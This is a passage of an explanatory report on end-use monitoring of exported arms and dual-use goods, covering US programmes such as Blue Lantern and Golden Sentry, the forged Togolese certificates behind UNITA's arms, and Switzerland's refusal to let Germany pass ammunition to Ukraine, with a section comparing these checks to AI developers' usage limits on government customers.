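# End-use monitoring of exported arms and dual-use goods, and what it suggests for limits on the use of AI

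## What exporters try to control after delivery

End-use monitoring means checking, before or after delivery, whether the buyer of weapons or other sensitive goods keeps its promises about them. Governments do most of this. A state that sells missiles to an ally usually wants the ally's forces to keep them under guard and use them only for purposes the two governments agreed on. After delivery, the seller has limited means of making sure that this happens. Firms that sell spyware or cloud computing to governments face a similar problem, as do developers of artificial intelligence (AI) that forbid certain military and intelligence uses of their models. The 2026 dispute between the developer Anthropic and the US Department of War has made the problem pressing for AI developers.

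Much of the vocabulary comes from the arms trade, especially from U.S. law. The United States is the world's largest provider of arms and military services to foreign partners, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### End use and end user

The end user is the person or body authorised to hold and use an item, and the end use is what that user actually does with it. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute and two partner organisations, similarly defines them as the "ultimate recipient" of a transfer and the "ultimate application" of the item.

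An approved end user can still put arms to an unapproved end use, as when a police force buys rifles to guard embassies and then fires them at strikers. An exporter can write its controls around either the user or the use. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Introduction to End User / End Use Controls for Exports of Military-List Equipment* (2014), a text agreed by a group of states that coordinate their export controls, describes the usual pattern, which is to control the end user when the export is a finished weapon and the end use when it is a component. A company that imports gyroscopes for its own missile would promise to use them only in that missile. The exporting state then often lets the country that makes the missile decide who gets it. Some states refuse to accept promises from brokers and other middlemen.

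Diversion is the movement of an item to an unauthorised holder or an unauthorised use. The US Commerce Department's inspectors use the word more narrowly, to mean that an item went to the wrong user or the wrong location. They list "unauthorized use" as a separate way for a buyer to break the rules.

### The three breaches in US law

The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 and the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 set the conditions on American arms. GAO sorts violations into three types: using an item for an unauthorised purpose, transferring it to an unauthorised entity, and failing to keep it secure.

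In a hypothetical case, the United States sells fifty armoured vehicles to a country that has agreed to use them only to defend its border. If the army drives them into the capital to break up a demonstration, it commits a purpose violation. If it lends ten of them to a neighbouring country without asking the US government, it commits a transfer violation, even if the neighbour is friendly. If it leaves them in an unfenced yard with the night-vision sights still fitted, it commits a security violation, even if nobody has stolen anything.

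Where an agreement does not limit the purposes of a sale, the buyer must keep to the general list in the Arms Export Control Act. *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*, a Congressional Research Service report from March 2012, gives that list: internal security, legitimate self-defence, collective action under the UN Charter or at the UN's request, and, in less developed countries, public works and other help with development. Breaking up a demonstration might well count as internal security, so without the clause about the border, the army in the purpose example may have broken no promise. The statutes do not define "internal security" or "legitimate self-defense", so the President or Congress has to decide what the terms cover when a case comes up.

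### Who oversees which kind of sale

American weapons reach foreign buyers mainly by two routes, and sensitive civilian products travel by another.

| Route | Seller | Who approves | Who checks on the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-to-government sale (Foreign Military Sales) | The US government | State Department | Defense Department, through a programme named Golden Sentry |
| Commercial arms sale under licence (Direct Commercial Sales) | A US company | State Department | State Department, through a programme named Blue Lantern |
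| Dual-use trade | Usually a company | Commerce Department, where the export needs a licence | Commerce Department |

In a government-to-government sale, the foreign state signs an agreement with the US government, which supplies the weapons from its own stocks or buys them from a manufacturer. The State Department decides whether the sale fits US policy. The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) carries out the sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) puts the value of all transfers through this system, including aid, at $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024.

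In a commercial sale, the foreign buyer deals with the company and the US government is not a party, though the company normally still needs an export licence from the State Department (Arabia, Lucas and Vassalotti, *Transfer of Defense Articles*, 2023). This is the larger route by licensed value. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) reports that the department licensed $226.8 billion of such sales in fiscal year 2025. But a licence permits a delivery and does not prove that one took place, so the two routes' totals are not directly comparable.

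Dual-use goods are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, certain chemicals and advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulates them and describes the share that needs a licence as relatively small. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, the end use, the end user and the end user's other activities. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* explains that the Treasury runs economic sanctions, the Defense Department helps assess licence applications, and units of the Justice and Homeland Security departments handle criminal penalties.

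Different buyers make different promises under these arrangements. A defence ministry that buys from the US government has made a promise to another state, and it will probably want to buy from that state again. A trading company that orders electronic parts may have no such relationship to protect, and if the parts need no licence, the order may have shipped without any official reviewing it.

### Four stages at which a supplier can act

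A supplier can vet the buyer before the sale, extract a promise at the sale, check after delivery, and penalise a breach.

The supplier has the most leverage during vetting, because it still has the goods. For a commercial arms sale, the State Department's licensing office asks the department's regional and policy bureaus whether the export suits US foreign policy. It may also check that the named end user is genuine, and can send the case to the Defense Department for a view on the technology. The office then approves the application, approves it with conditions, returns it for correction or denies it. Congress must also receive notice of sales that meet certain criteria, such as a high value, and has a set period to object.

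The buyer's paperwork needs two separate checks at this stage. Domit and colleagues distinguish authentication, which means checking whether a document is forged, from verification, which means checking whether its contents are true. A certificate with a genuine stamp and signature can still contain false information if the minister who signed it is complicit.

The promise is called an assurance. It can be negative (no re-export without the supplier's consent) or positive ("for national military use"). Its legal weight varies. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, some states put assurances into treaties or into contracts that a court can enforce, while others treat them as political or commercial commitments within a longer relationship. The most common format is a certificate that the exporting country designs and the final recipient signs. An assurance normally has no expiry date and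 applies for as long as the equipment remains usable, so an assurance for an aircraft may outlast the government that signed it.

US law requires a monitoring programme for exported arms that gives "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that buyers are complying. After delivery, officials, often from the local US embassy, carry out post-shipment verifications, in which they visit the site, count the items and go through the records. The Commerce Department does similar checks on dual-use goods and gives each check one of three ratings, described in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). "Favorable" means that the end user is complying, "unfavorable" means that there are signs that it is not, and "unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company would not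 cooperate or could not be found.

An inspector on a visit can check whether the missile with the right serial number is in its container, but can learn very little from a rifle in its rack about where it was last month or whom the soldier was aiming at. US law makes some allowance for this. Any US government agreement since November 1999 to sell or lease an item on its munitions list must reserve the right to verify credible reports of use for an unauthorised purpose. The supplier can use this right only if someone makes such a report.

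The US State Department can suspend or revoke an export licence without notice, and the government can halt or cancel its own sales contracts in "unusual or compelling circumstances" if the national interest requires it. Neither step requires a finding that the buyer broke a promise. For the heaviest penalty, the President or Congress must find that the buyer committed a substantial violation, meaning one that is serious either in the quantity of arms involved or in its consequences. The buyer then loses access to further sales, credit and deliveries it has already ordered, until the President determines that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it will not recur. If the President alone made the finding, he can let cash sales and outstanding deliveries continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm US security. According to the Congressional Research Service,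 neither the President nor Congress made such a finding between the law's overhaul in 1976 and March 2012, although administrations suspended deliveries or refused new orders several times.

For dual-use goods, an unfavourable rating should put the parties on an internal watch list and open a lead for investigators. An unverified rating should put them on the same watch list and lead to their nomination for the department's Unverified List.

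Most of these penalties affect future deliveries. The buyer keeps the fifty armoured vehicles whatever the US government decides, and can use them until they need something that only the supplier can provide.

### Usage limits and the ways of supplying a model

A usage limit is a developer's rule, in a policy or a contract, that forbids certain uses of its AI model or service. A developer might allow a government to translate documents with its model but not to identify political dissidents from their messages. Such a rule resembles the purpose clause in an arms agreement. A contract can also restrict who else may have access to the model and specify how the customer must protect it, which would correspond to the rules on transfer and security. But the developer is a company, and it must rely on its contract, its technical controls and its willingness to lose the customer to enforce these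 limits.

An AI developer's technical control over a model depends on where the model runs. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run it.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and the customer sends requests over a network. In principle, the supplier can record requests, screen them automatically, block some of them, change the model or close the account. In practice, the contract may limit what the supplier can read or keep, and if a cloud partner runs the service, the partner may have the records instead of the developer. Reading a request also may not reveal its purpose, since a request to summarise a list of names and addresses may look the same whether the customer is planning an evacuation or a round of arrests.

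In a classified deployment, the government runs the model on secret networks that the developer may be unable to see into. The developer then relies mostly on the contract terms and on what it trained the model to refuse before delivery. It can also decline to supply the next version, which matters more as the installed one goes out of date. Any other control depends on the government's consent. A contract could provide for audits, or for staff with security clearances to monitor the system, but the government decides whom it lets in.

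If a developer publishes a model's weights or hands them to a government, that government can run the model on its own machines without telling anyone, copy it, and train it further, including to remove refusals the developer built in. The developer can still go to court under its licence if it learns of a breach, but it cannot recall the copy. If anyone can download the weights, there may be no identifiable buyer to vet.

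A government can get the same model in more than one of these ways, so a developer that can enforce a rule on one system may have to trust the government to follow it on another.

### Four questions for each case

A missile sale and a spyware contract do not have much in common on the surface. Four questions make it possible to compare them.

1. What did the buyer promise? The exact wording matters, as the armoured vehicles showed, and so does who signed it and whether any court or government could enforce it.
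2. What could the supplier see? A right of inspection in a contract may be worth little if the site is in a war zone or the buyer can turn inspectors away at the gate.
3. How did breaches come to light? GAO lists several channels for American arms, among them embassy checks, news reports and social media, intelligence, and buyers who report themselves. A supplier that mostly learns of misuse from the newspapers has a monitoring system that is not doing much of the work. An absence of known breaches is also hard to read, since it can mean that buyers behaved well or that nobody was in a position to notice.
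4. What followed? The supplier may have cut the buyer off, asked for a correction, or carried on selling. Where it did nothing, it makes a difference whether it lacked the power to act or had the power and valued the relationship more.

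## End-use certificates and the buyer's promise

A buyer of arms usually makes its promise in an end-use certificate, which is often no more than a page or two long. The certificate lists the exporter, the importer, any broker and the end user, along with a description of the goods, their quantity and their stated use. The buyer's most important promise is usually the retransfer clause, in which it agrees not to pass the goods to anyone else without the exporting state's consent. Some certificates also give the exporter a right to inspect the goods later.

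Most of the certificate concerns who will hold the goods. The line about their use is often short, and the exporter has little to check it against. Poitevin (2011), in *Enhancing End-Use Controls on Arms Transfers*, pointed out that exporting states have trouble judging how an authorised buyer will behave when they decide on a licence.

For a government purchase, the defence ministry or the army staff normally signs the end-use certificate. The exporting state can then check that the certificate is authentic, though not that the signatory told the truth. Its embassy can ask the ministry whether it issued the certificate. The exporting state can also ask for an apostille, a standard document in which one state confirms to others that a signature and seal are genuine.

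Unlike an end-use certificate, a delivery certificate contains no promise about what happens to the goods after they arrive. The importing state issues it only to confirm that they have arrived. A treaty-level assurance is a promise between two governments that can cover every sale between them for decades, while an end-use certificate normally covers a single order.

### From application to shipment

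Suppose that a small country's army wants 2,000 rifles and hires a broker, who finds a factory abroad.

1. The factory asks for an end-use certificate. The ministry signs one and gives it to the broker to pass on. A dishonest broker can raise the quantity, forge a second certificate from the first, or pay an official to sign for rifles that the army never ordered.
2. The factory applies for an export licence and attaches the certificate. Officials should check that the paper is genuine, and should find the ministry's contact details for themselves, since the telephone number on a forged letterhead may belong to the forger. The Small Arms Survey (2008), a research project in Geneva, found that traffickers forge some certificates outright but buy many others from corrupt officials, who may also agree to vouch for them later.
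3. Officials should also ask whether the order makes sense. If the army has 3,000 soldiers and the certificate is for 20,000 rifles, something is wrong even if every signature is real.
4. The state grants the licence and the goods leave. The broker has often arranged the transport too, and an aircraft with papers for one country can land in another.
5. The exporter may ask for a delivery certificate. Whoever forged the first document can forge this one as well.

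Weapons can also reach someone other than the stated user even when the end-use certificate was accurate at signing. GRIP (2019), a Belgian research group, describes how Islamic State captured machine guns and rockets that Bulgaria had legally sold to Iraq.

### Togo's certificates and the arming of UNITA

UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, went back to war after it lost the 1992 election, and in 1993 the UN Security Council banned arms sales to it. Its leader, Jonas Savimbi, therefore needed a state that would pose as the end user. The Council's *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000) explains how he found one. The panel relied heavily on defectors, but used their testimony only where other sources backed it up.

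Savimbi first got certificates from Zaire, whose president, Mobutu Sese Seko, took diamonds and cash for them. Savimbi doubted that Mobutu would last, and in 1993 he sent an officer to tell Togo's president, Gnassingbé Eyadéma, that UNITA needed weapons and "credible end-user certificates". Eyadéma agreed, and the officer gave him a packet of diamonds about the size of a passport. By the officer's account, Togo would keep a share of each shipment, normally 20 per cent, in arms or in cash. After Mobutu fell in May 1997, the panel found, Eyadéma became UNITA's main supplier of certificates. A broker used them to buy arms in Eastern Europe, mostly in Bulgaria.

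The UN Security Council's *Final Report of the Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions* (2000) contradicts that account, in which the certificates were genuine documents with false contents. A second UN team examined 18 certificates, provided by Bulgaria, that named Togo as the buyer. It compared the originals with sample signatures and seals collected in Togo and concluded that all 18 were forgeries. Togo admitted to issuing only one certificate, which its army chief had signed in July 1997 and given to UNITA's representative. That certificate never turned up among the suppliers. The team believed that the forgers had used it as a model, because the forgeries carried the same officer's signature and began to appear that same month.

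Copying a Togolese certificate would not have taken much skill. It was a letter on official paper with a seal, a coat of arms and a signature, and officials in Eastern Europe did not know what Togo's documents were supposed to look like. Bulgarian firms filled nine of the 18 orders in whole or in part. They shipped about $14 million worth of arms, including 6,300 anti-tank rockets, 100 anti-aircraft missiles and some 14 million cartridges.

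There were warning signs. The certificates mixed French and English. Some had come by express mail from Dubai, sent by the arms trafficker Victor Bout, whose airline then carried most of the weapons. Most of the 38 flights headed for east and central Africa, and the UN team mentions only one that stopped in Togo. Bulgaria was also willing to sell Togo much more than Togo's army seemed to need, and a critique published by the University of Pennsylvania African Studies Center complained that the UN team had never asked why.

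The two UN inquiries disagreed about how much Bulgaria knew. The first panel named it as a state that sold arms with little or no regard for where they ended up. RFE/RL reported that Bulgaria's envoy rejected this as "absolutely unfounded". The second team accepted that Bulgarian officials and firms had thought the certificates authentic. Even if they did, the critique has a point. A telephone call to Togo might not have exposed the forgeries, since the officer whose signature was on them had already given UNITA a real certificate. But comparing the order with the size of Togo's army would not have depended on anyone in Togo being honest.

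Checking did work in another case. In 1995 and 1996, somebody presented forged Zambian end-use certificates to several suppliers, probably on UNITA's behalf. Ukraine stopped its sale, and Russia investigated and cancelled an order for surface-to-air missiles. Zambia investigated when it learned of the forgeries, and as far as the UN Security Council's panel could tell, it had nothing to hide. Bulgaria said it had also cancelled its sale, but the panel received information, which it could not confirm, that ammunition had reached UNITA anyway.

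### Differences between national certificates

An official in Bulgaria would have a better chance of spotting a fake certificate from Togo if all countries used similar certificates with proper security features. But states have never agreed on a single form, or on which buyers need a certificate. In 1987 Alan Clark, a British trade minister, told Parliament that Britain required an end-user or import certificate only when the recipient was not a government body. He declined to say how the government checked these certificates.

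Bromley and Griffiths, in *End-User Certificates*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that standards for issuing and verifying these documents were not always adequate or properly monitored. They thought better standards would do a lot to keep small arms off the illicit market. Several sets of model rules exist. A study published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, compared a sample of national certificates with minimum standards from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the European Union. *Strengthening End Use/r Control Systems to Prevent Arms Diversion*, by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), looked for common ground within regions. The Arms Trade Treaty obliges importing states to give exporters relevant information on request, which can include end-use documents, but it prescribes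 no format.

The European Union has gone furthest towards a common form. In January 2021 it adopted a decision on features that every certificate for small arms exports must have, according to WorldECR's *New EU approach to end-user certificates ‘will reduce risk of SALW diversion’* (2021).

A standard form helps prevent forgery, but it does little to stop a minister from selling a genuine certificate. Romania had exported arms on certificates from Burkina Faso, which the UN Security Council's second team judged authentic, although the officer named on them denied signing them. The team still concluded that the arms had been diverted. According to UNODA's study, certificates are effective only as part of a wider system in which officials weigh the risk of diversion before they grant a licence.

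### Switzerland's refusal to let Germany pass on ammunition

Swiss law relied on the buyer's promise for decades. Under the old Article 18 of the War Materiel Act, reproduced in the Swiss Parliament's *Kriegsmaterialgesetz (Aufnahme einer Abweichungskompetenz für den Bundesrat). Änderung* (2025), an export licence normally required the buyer's government to declare that it would not re-export the goods. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Germany asked Switzerland for consent to give Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made 35-millimetre ammunition that Germany had long held for its Gepard anti-aircraft tanks.

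On 3 June 2022, Switzerland refused Germany's request to transfer Swiss-made war materiel to Ukraine. It also refused Denmark's request to pass on 22 Swiss-made Piranha III armoured vehicles. The German defence minister wrote again in October and received a second refusal on 3 November, which the Swiss economics ministry (EAER) set out in *No approval for the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine* (2022). Swissinfo, the country's international broadcaster, reported that Spain and the Netherlands were also refused.

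The government gave two legal grounds. The first was the War Materiel Act, which barred exports to any country involved in an international armed conflict. The government held that it could not consent to a transfer that it would have to refuse as a direct export. The second was the law of neutrality. EDA's *Faktenblatt* (2026), a factsheet from the Swiss foreign ministry, explains that this law does not generally forbid private companies to sell arms to a country at war, but it does require equal treatment. If Switzerland restricts such sales to Russia, it must also restrict them to Ukraine. The Act is stricter in some respects. For example, it also bars exports to countries in a civil war.

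On the day of the first refusal, however, the government let Swiss firms keep supplying components to arms makers in Germany and Italy, even if the finished weapons might end up in Ukraine. Its usual practice was to allow this if the Swiss parts made up less than half of the weapon's value, according to *Ukraine* (2022), a statement from the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO). Germany could therefore send Ukraine a German weapon containing Swiss parts without Swiss consent, although it needed that consent to send Swiss ammunition.

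Germany kept its promise, at least for the Gepard ammunition. Switzerland does inspect some exported arms abroad, but it learned of this plan without inspectors because Germany asked first. Switzerland also had no physical means of stopping the shipment. Germany could have sent the rounds and apologised afterwards, but it argued its case in public instead.

Germany also restarted production of Gepard ammunition at home instead of buying it from Switzerland, a decision that worried Swiss suppliers interviewed for Swissinfo's *Re-export ban ‘beginning of end’ for Swiss defence firms*. The Dutch parliament voted to stop buying Swiss arms after Switzerland blocked the transfer of 96 Leopard 1 tanks stored in Italy, Swissinfo reported.

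Swiss arms exports fell by 27 per cent in 2023 and by another 5 per cent in 2024, according to official figures reported by SpaceWar. They rose by 43 per cent in 2025, to 948 million Swiss francs, which would put them back at about their 2022 level. Swissinfo's *Swiss Arms Exports Jump as European Defense Spending Booms* attributes the two bad years to buyers who avoided Swiss products because of the re-export ban. That is plausible, but exports recovered while the ban was still in force, and Germany was the biggest customer. Swiss firms probably lost orders because of the ban during a European arms boom, but the export totals don't show how many.

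The Swiss government responded cautiously at first. The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Kriegsmaterialgesetzes* (2025) proposed letting it depart from the licensing criteria in exceptional circumstances and for a limited time. Parliament went further in December 2025. The new Article 18, printed in the Swiss Parliament's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026), allows the government to demand a declaration against re-export where foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it, but no longer obliges it to do so as a rule. The amendment also allows exports to a list of partner states even when they are at war, unless exceptional circumstances and Swiss interests call for a refusal. Opponents forced a referendum. Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026) reports that the amendment passed on 29 November 2026 with 54.3 per cent of the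 vote, and that the list covers 36 partner states. The government still has to decide when the amendment takes effect.

The new law will probably not release Germany's ammunition. It has no clause on declarations that buyers have already signed. *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (Keaten, 2026) reports that direct deliveries to countries at war, such as Ukraine, remain prohibited. According to the foreign ministry's factsheet, the duties of neutrality continue whatever the Act says, including when Switzerland decides whether to consent to a re-export. The Social Democratic party, which opposed the change, expected the government to keep blocking re-exports to Ukraine on this ground (SP Schweiz, 2025). The law mainly benefits future buyers, who may no longer have to sign such declarations.

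### Whether a certificate binds a buyer who means to cheat

A common complaint about certificates is that they bind only buyers who already meant to comply. Togo and Germany seem to support this, since Togo's leaders were helping UNITA all along and Germany is a law-abiding ally of most of its suppliers.

Germany had held the ammunition for many years, and by 2022 it had a strong reason to want out of its promise, but it kept it anyway. Such a promise can therefore constrain a buyer whose aims have changed, provided that the buyer still cares about keeping its word or about the next purchase.

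Defenders reply that a certificate also creates liability and gives the exporter a ground for refusing later sales. The UNITA case shows little sign of that liability. A forger has promised nothing in his own name, and Togo could truthfully disown all 18 certificates. The first UN panel recommended penalties, such as a three-year arms embargo, for governments that had deliberately helped UNITA, but these were for breaking UN sanctions and would have applied without any certificate.

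Refusing later sales is a better threat, but it depends on whether the buyer needs the supplier more than the supplier needs the buyer. Bulgaria could hardly punish Togo by withholding spare parts, because Togo was not a regular customer. In the Swiss dispute, the buyers had the leverage, and they turned away from a supplier that had only held them to their promise.

The best argument for certificates is that a buyer who has to produce one must get it from somewhere, which costs money and leaves traces. Savimbi paid for his with diamonds, cash and a share of the weapons. Ukraine and Russia could check the forged Zambian certificates, and the check stopped a buyer who had no intention of complying. Even the 18 forgeries were useful, because investigators could trace them to the firm that had presented them and to the man who had posted some of them from Dubai.

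End-use certificates depend on someone checking them and what happens to the arms after export. The Small Arms Survey (2008) found that the ten leading exporters of small arms used delivery checks too little and largely neglected to monitor end use. Bulgaria's shipments under the forged certificates ended in 1998, but the UN team did not examine the signatures until 2000. By then the Angolan army had destroyed most of UNITA's capacity for conventional war.

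## Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry: US checks on exported arms

US officials check on some exported arms through Blue Lantern, the State Department's programme for commercial sales, and Golden Sentry, the Defense Department's programme for government-to-government sales. Both programmes are better at checking who holds a weapon and whether it is locked up than how the holder uses it.

### How Blue Lantern works

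The State Department can check any defence export it licenses, under the *End-use monitoring* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, but it checks a few hundred a year, starting from a watch list. The list had about 295,000 entities in fiscal year 2025, up from about 241,000 the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm that summarises the programme's annual report.

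When a licence application names someone who seems to be on the list, officials review the match and may order a check. In fiscal 2025 they reviewed 173,514 matches, 69 per cent more than in 2024. They started checks on just over 390 licences and applications in 82 countries, or roughly one for every 440 matches. Many matches were presumably people or companies that only shared a name with someone on the list.

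A check can take place at three points:

- **Before the licence.** Officials confirm that the foreign buyer and any middlemen are genuine and that the deal is what the application describes. If something is wrong, the department can still refuse.
- **After the licence but before shipment.** Officials ask much the same questions while the goods are still with the exporter.
- **After shipment.** Embassy staff usually do this one. According to the Congressional Research Service, they talk to the end user and any intermediaries as well as inspecting sites and documents, and they also check that the buyer has kept to any special conditions in the licence.

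If the result is unfavourable, the department can deny the application or return it to the exporter, remove the suspect party from a licence, update the watch list, or refer the case to its compliance office, which brings civil enforcement actions. A licence normally lasts four years, so a check made after the first shipment can still affect later ones.

The summary of the annual report does not give the number of licence applications, so the share that Blue Lantern checks has to be a rough estimate. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025) quotes a State Department official as saying that the department received nearly 3,000 applications for exports to South Korea over three years, or about 1,000 a year. These covered items worth nearly $8 billion in total, while the department licensed $226.8 billion of commercial sales worldwide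 in fiscal 2025 alone. South Korea therefore accounts for a little over 1 per cent of the trade by value. The worldwide number of applications is probably more than ten times South Korea's, which would mean that Blue Lantern checks less than about 4 per cent of them.

The South Korean figures also show that the department rarely denies an application. It approved about 82 per cent of the applications, returned nearly all the others because they were incomplete or needed more information, and denied three.

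### Why 27 per cent is not a diversion rate

The State Department closed more than 350 Blue Lantern cases in fiscal 2025, and 27 per cent of them were unfavourable. Officials choose which cases to check and look for suspicious ones, which is the main reason the figure does not show that more than a quarter of American commercial arms exports go astray.

Suppose companies apply for 10,000 licences, 200 of the applications have a problem, and officials have time for 400 checks. If their watch list works well, those 400 might include 100 of the bad cases. A quarter of the checks would then be unfavourable, even though only 2 per cent of all applications had a problem, and officials would have missed the other 100 bad cases.

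An unfavourable result also covers much more than diversion. The most common cause in fiscal 2025 was a refusal to cooperate (55 cases), followed by derogatory information about the foreign party or doubts about its reliability (29), and failure to confirm that it had ordered or received the goods (20). In nine cases officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed, and in five the storage was not secure. These add up to 118, but only about 95 checks (27 per cent of 350) were unfavourable, so some probably had more than one cause. A company that refuses to open its books may be hiding a diversion, or may just not want American officials on its premises. If the check came before the licence was issued, the goods had not yet been exported and could not have been diverted.

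The fiscal 2024 figures include a category closer to diversion, unauthorised re-export or retransfer. It accounted for only four of that year's 123 unfavourable cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. Another 22 involved a party that was not on the licence. The true number of diversions could be higher, since some of the firms that refused to cooperate may have been hiding them.

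Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. The unfavourable rate fell from 36 per cent in fiscal 2024 to 27 per cent in 2025, but the number of new checks rose by about a third, and officials may have added cases that looked less suspicious. Regional rates are even harder to interpret because they are based on fewer checks. The rate for South and Central Asia tripled, from 16.7 to 50 per cent, but the region had only about six new checks in 2024 and 16 in 2025 (about 2 and 4 per cent of the total), so a handful of cases could account for the whole change.

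Blue Lantern's results are best taken as a measure of how well officials choose which buyers to check. If only 1 per cent of checks had been unfavourable, buyers might have been honest, or officials might have been checking the wrong ones. Officials would need to check a random sample of licences to learn how common problems are in the trade as a whole.

### Golden Sentry's two levels of checks

Golden Sentry depends mostly on Defense Department teams at US embassies, which also manage the arms sales. For ordinary equipment, each team must make at least one routine check a quarter, which it does in the course of other duties. GAO describes a visit on which officials saw American helicopters undergoing maintenance and then filled in a monitoring report. Such visits sometimes reveal possible problems. One official noticed markings on some vehicles which suggested that the buyer had given them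 to a unit the United States had not approved.

For more sensitive items, the Defense Department requires enhanced monitoring, which starts before delivery. Under the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026), which sets the Pentagon's rules for this level, security specialists must normally inspect and certify the place where the buyer will store the weapons. If the fence or locks fall short, the buyer must fix them or compensate in some other way before the weapons arrive. The certification rule does not apply to night-vision devices, encryption equipment or deliveries to places that the agency designates as hostile.

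After delivery, the embassy team assesses the storage site every year and counts the items by serial number. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for signs of tampering. Another team found during a count that some night-vision devices were missing. For some weapons, the United States requires extra measures at the buyer's expense, such as frequent testing or keeping the item in American custody.

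An annual count works well for a missile that sits in a bunker for years, but less well for equipment that soldiers carry around. It can show that a missile is gone, but not whether the army fired, lost or sold it.

### Weapons in the right hands and used for the wrong purpose

In 2022 GAO found that the Defense Department had not designed Golden Sentry, its monitoring programme, to detect whether buyers used American arms for unauthorised purposes. This is a large gap, because the law requires the programme to cover how buyers use arms as well as how they transfer and secure them. GAO recommended that the department evaluate whether Golden Sentry gave reasonable assurance that buyers used equipment only as intended, and plan how to fix any shortcomings. In September 2024, almost two years later, officials said they were working with the State Department on a study of the programme.

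Embassy teams must report any sign of unauthorised use they come across, but they spend their visits mostly checking serial numbers and door locks. Blue Lantern may have a similar gap. Its formal aims include checking that buyers use arms for the approved purpose, yet misuse by the approved holder was not among the leading causes of unfavourable results in fiscal 2024 or 2025.

Even when someone notices a possible misuse, the terms of the sale may be too vague to act on. In one case GAO examined, the Pentagon's arms sales agency reported that a foreign partner might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. State Department officials decided there was no violation, because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. They told the embassy to clarify the requirements with the partner. Limits on use therefore need precise wording as well as monitoring.

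### What happened to 158 reports of possible violations

In a September 2025 audit, GAO examined how the US government responded to possible breaches in government-to-government transfers. The Pentagon's arms sales agency keeps a list of such incidents. In February 2025 the list had 158 entries, most of them from 2019 to 2024.

Embassy teams found many of the incidents. Foreign partners reported 15, mostly losses, storage problems and modifications. Officials learned of 12 from news outlets or social media, including CNN, *The New York Times* and X. The agency's own inspectors found four during visits, and intelligence revealed two. The list leaves out three incidents that GAO found had been reported directly to the State Department. It also omits violations that nobody noticed, and monitors who count serial numbers will mostly find discrepancies in those numbers. The small share of incidents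 found through the press therefore does not show that official monitoring catches most violations.

The State Department is responsible for investigating. For nearly half of the incidents, the list had no information about how far the investigation had got or what it had found:

| State Department information on the list | Open | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some information on status or findings | 20 | 62 | 82 |
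| None | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Total | 53 | 105 | 158 |

Of the 62 closed cases with some information, 30 had no clear finding, such as whether a violation had occurred, so 32 of the 105 closed cases had a clear finding. The list may understate the department's work, since officials said they looked into every incident and did not always update the entries. But they could not readily say how many they had reviewed, and they had to search old emails to answer GAO's questions.

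Some individual cases are hard to excuse. In April 2022 the department learned that an adversary had obtained American arms, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was listed. The case was closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it. Another official did not remember a 2020 report that a US military vehicle had ended up with a terrorist organisation, and that case was still open five years later.

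GAO also studied 12 incidents closely, each involving a different foreign partner. While those incidents were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 partners. GAO chose the incidents for variety, so they do not represent the whole list, and an open investigation does not prove that a partner did anything wrong. Some violations, such as a missing padlock, are too minor to justify delaying a fighter sale. But for ten of the 12 incidents, the State Department could produce no record of any finding or action, so officials deciding on the new sales would have had trouble learning how serious the earlier problem was.

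Of the 158 incidents, the department reported three to Congress as violations between January 2019 and February 2025. One was a failure to secure equipment properly. The other two took place in the same country and involved a hostile armed group operating American vehicles. The law does not require the department to report every incident, only substantial violations that may have occurred and any unauthorised transfer that did occur, however small. The department could not confirm that it had told Congress about five apparently unauthorised transfers on the list. Officials also said they usually considered a report only after confirming a violation, but the law requires one for a substantial violation as soon as there is information that it may have happened.

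Penalties were rare, but after one transfer violation the department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. In another case, it wrote a letter to a partner after confirming that the partner had moved American fighter jets to bases the United States had not approved.

Officials blamed competing responsibilities for the lack of guidance and for the delay in building their own tracking system. Incentives are also a problem. A Defense Department official told GAO that embassy teams might not report badly stored night-vision devices because a formal report could disrupt relations with the partner. The teams have to keep working with the army they monitor, and asking informally for a lock to be replaced may well get it done faster than a report to Washington would. But Washington then has no record of the partner's lapses when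 the next sale comes up.

The Intercept (2025) reported that specialists in arms trafficking were dismayed by the audit. One of them, Kathi Lynn Austin, called the state of American monitoring "really shocking". The State Department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which included setting deadlines for investigations and keeping records of their findings. The department already had written guidance for a separate process on civilian harm.

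### Inventories in wartime: Ukraine and Israel

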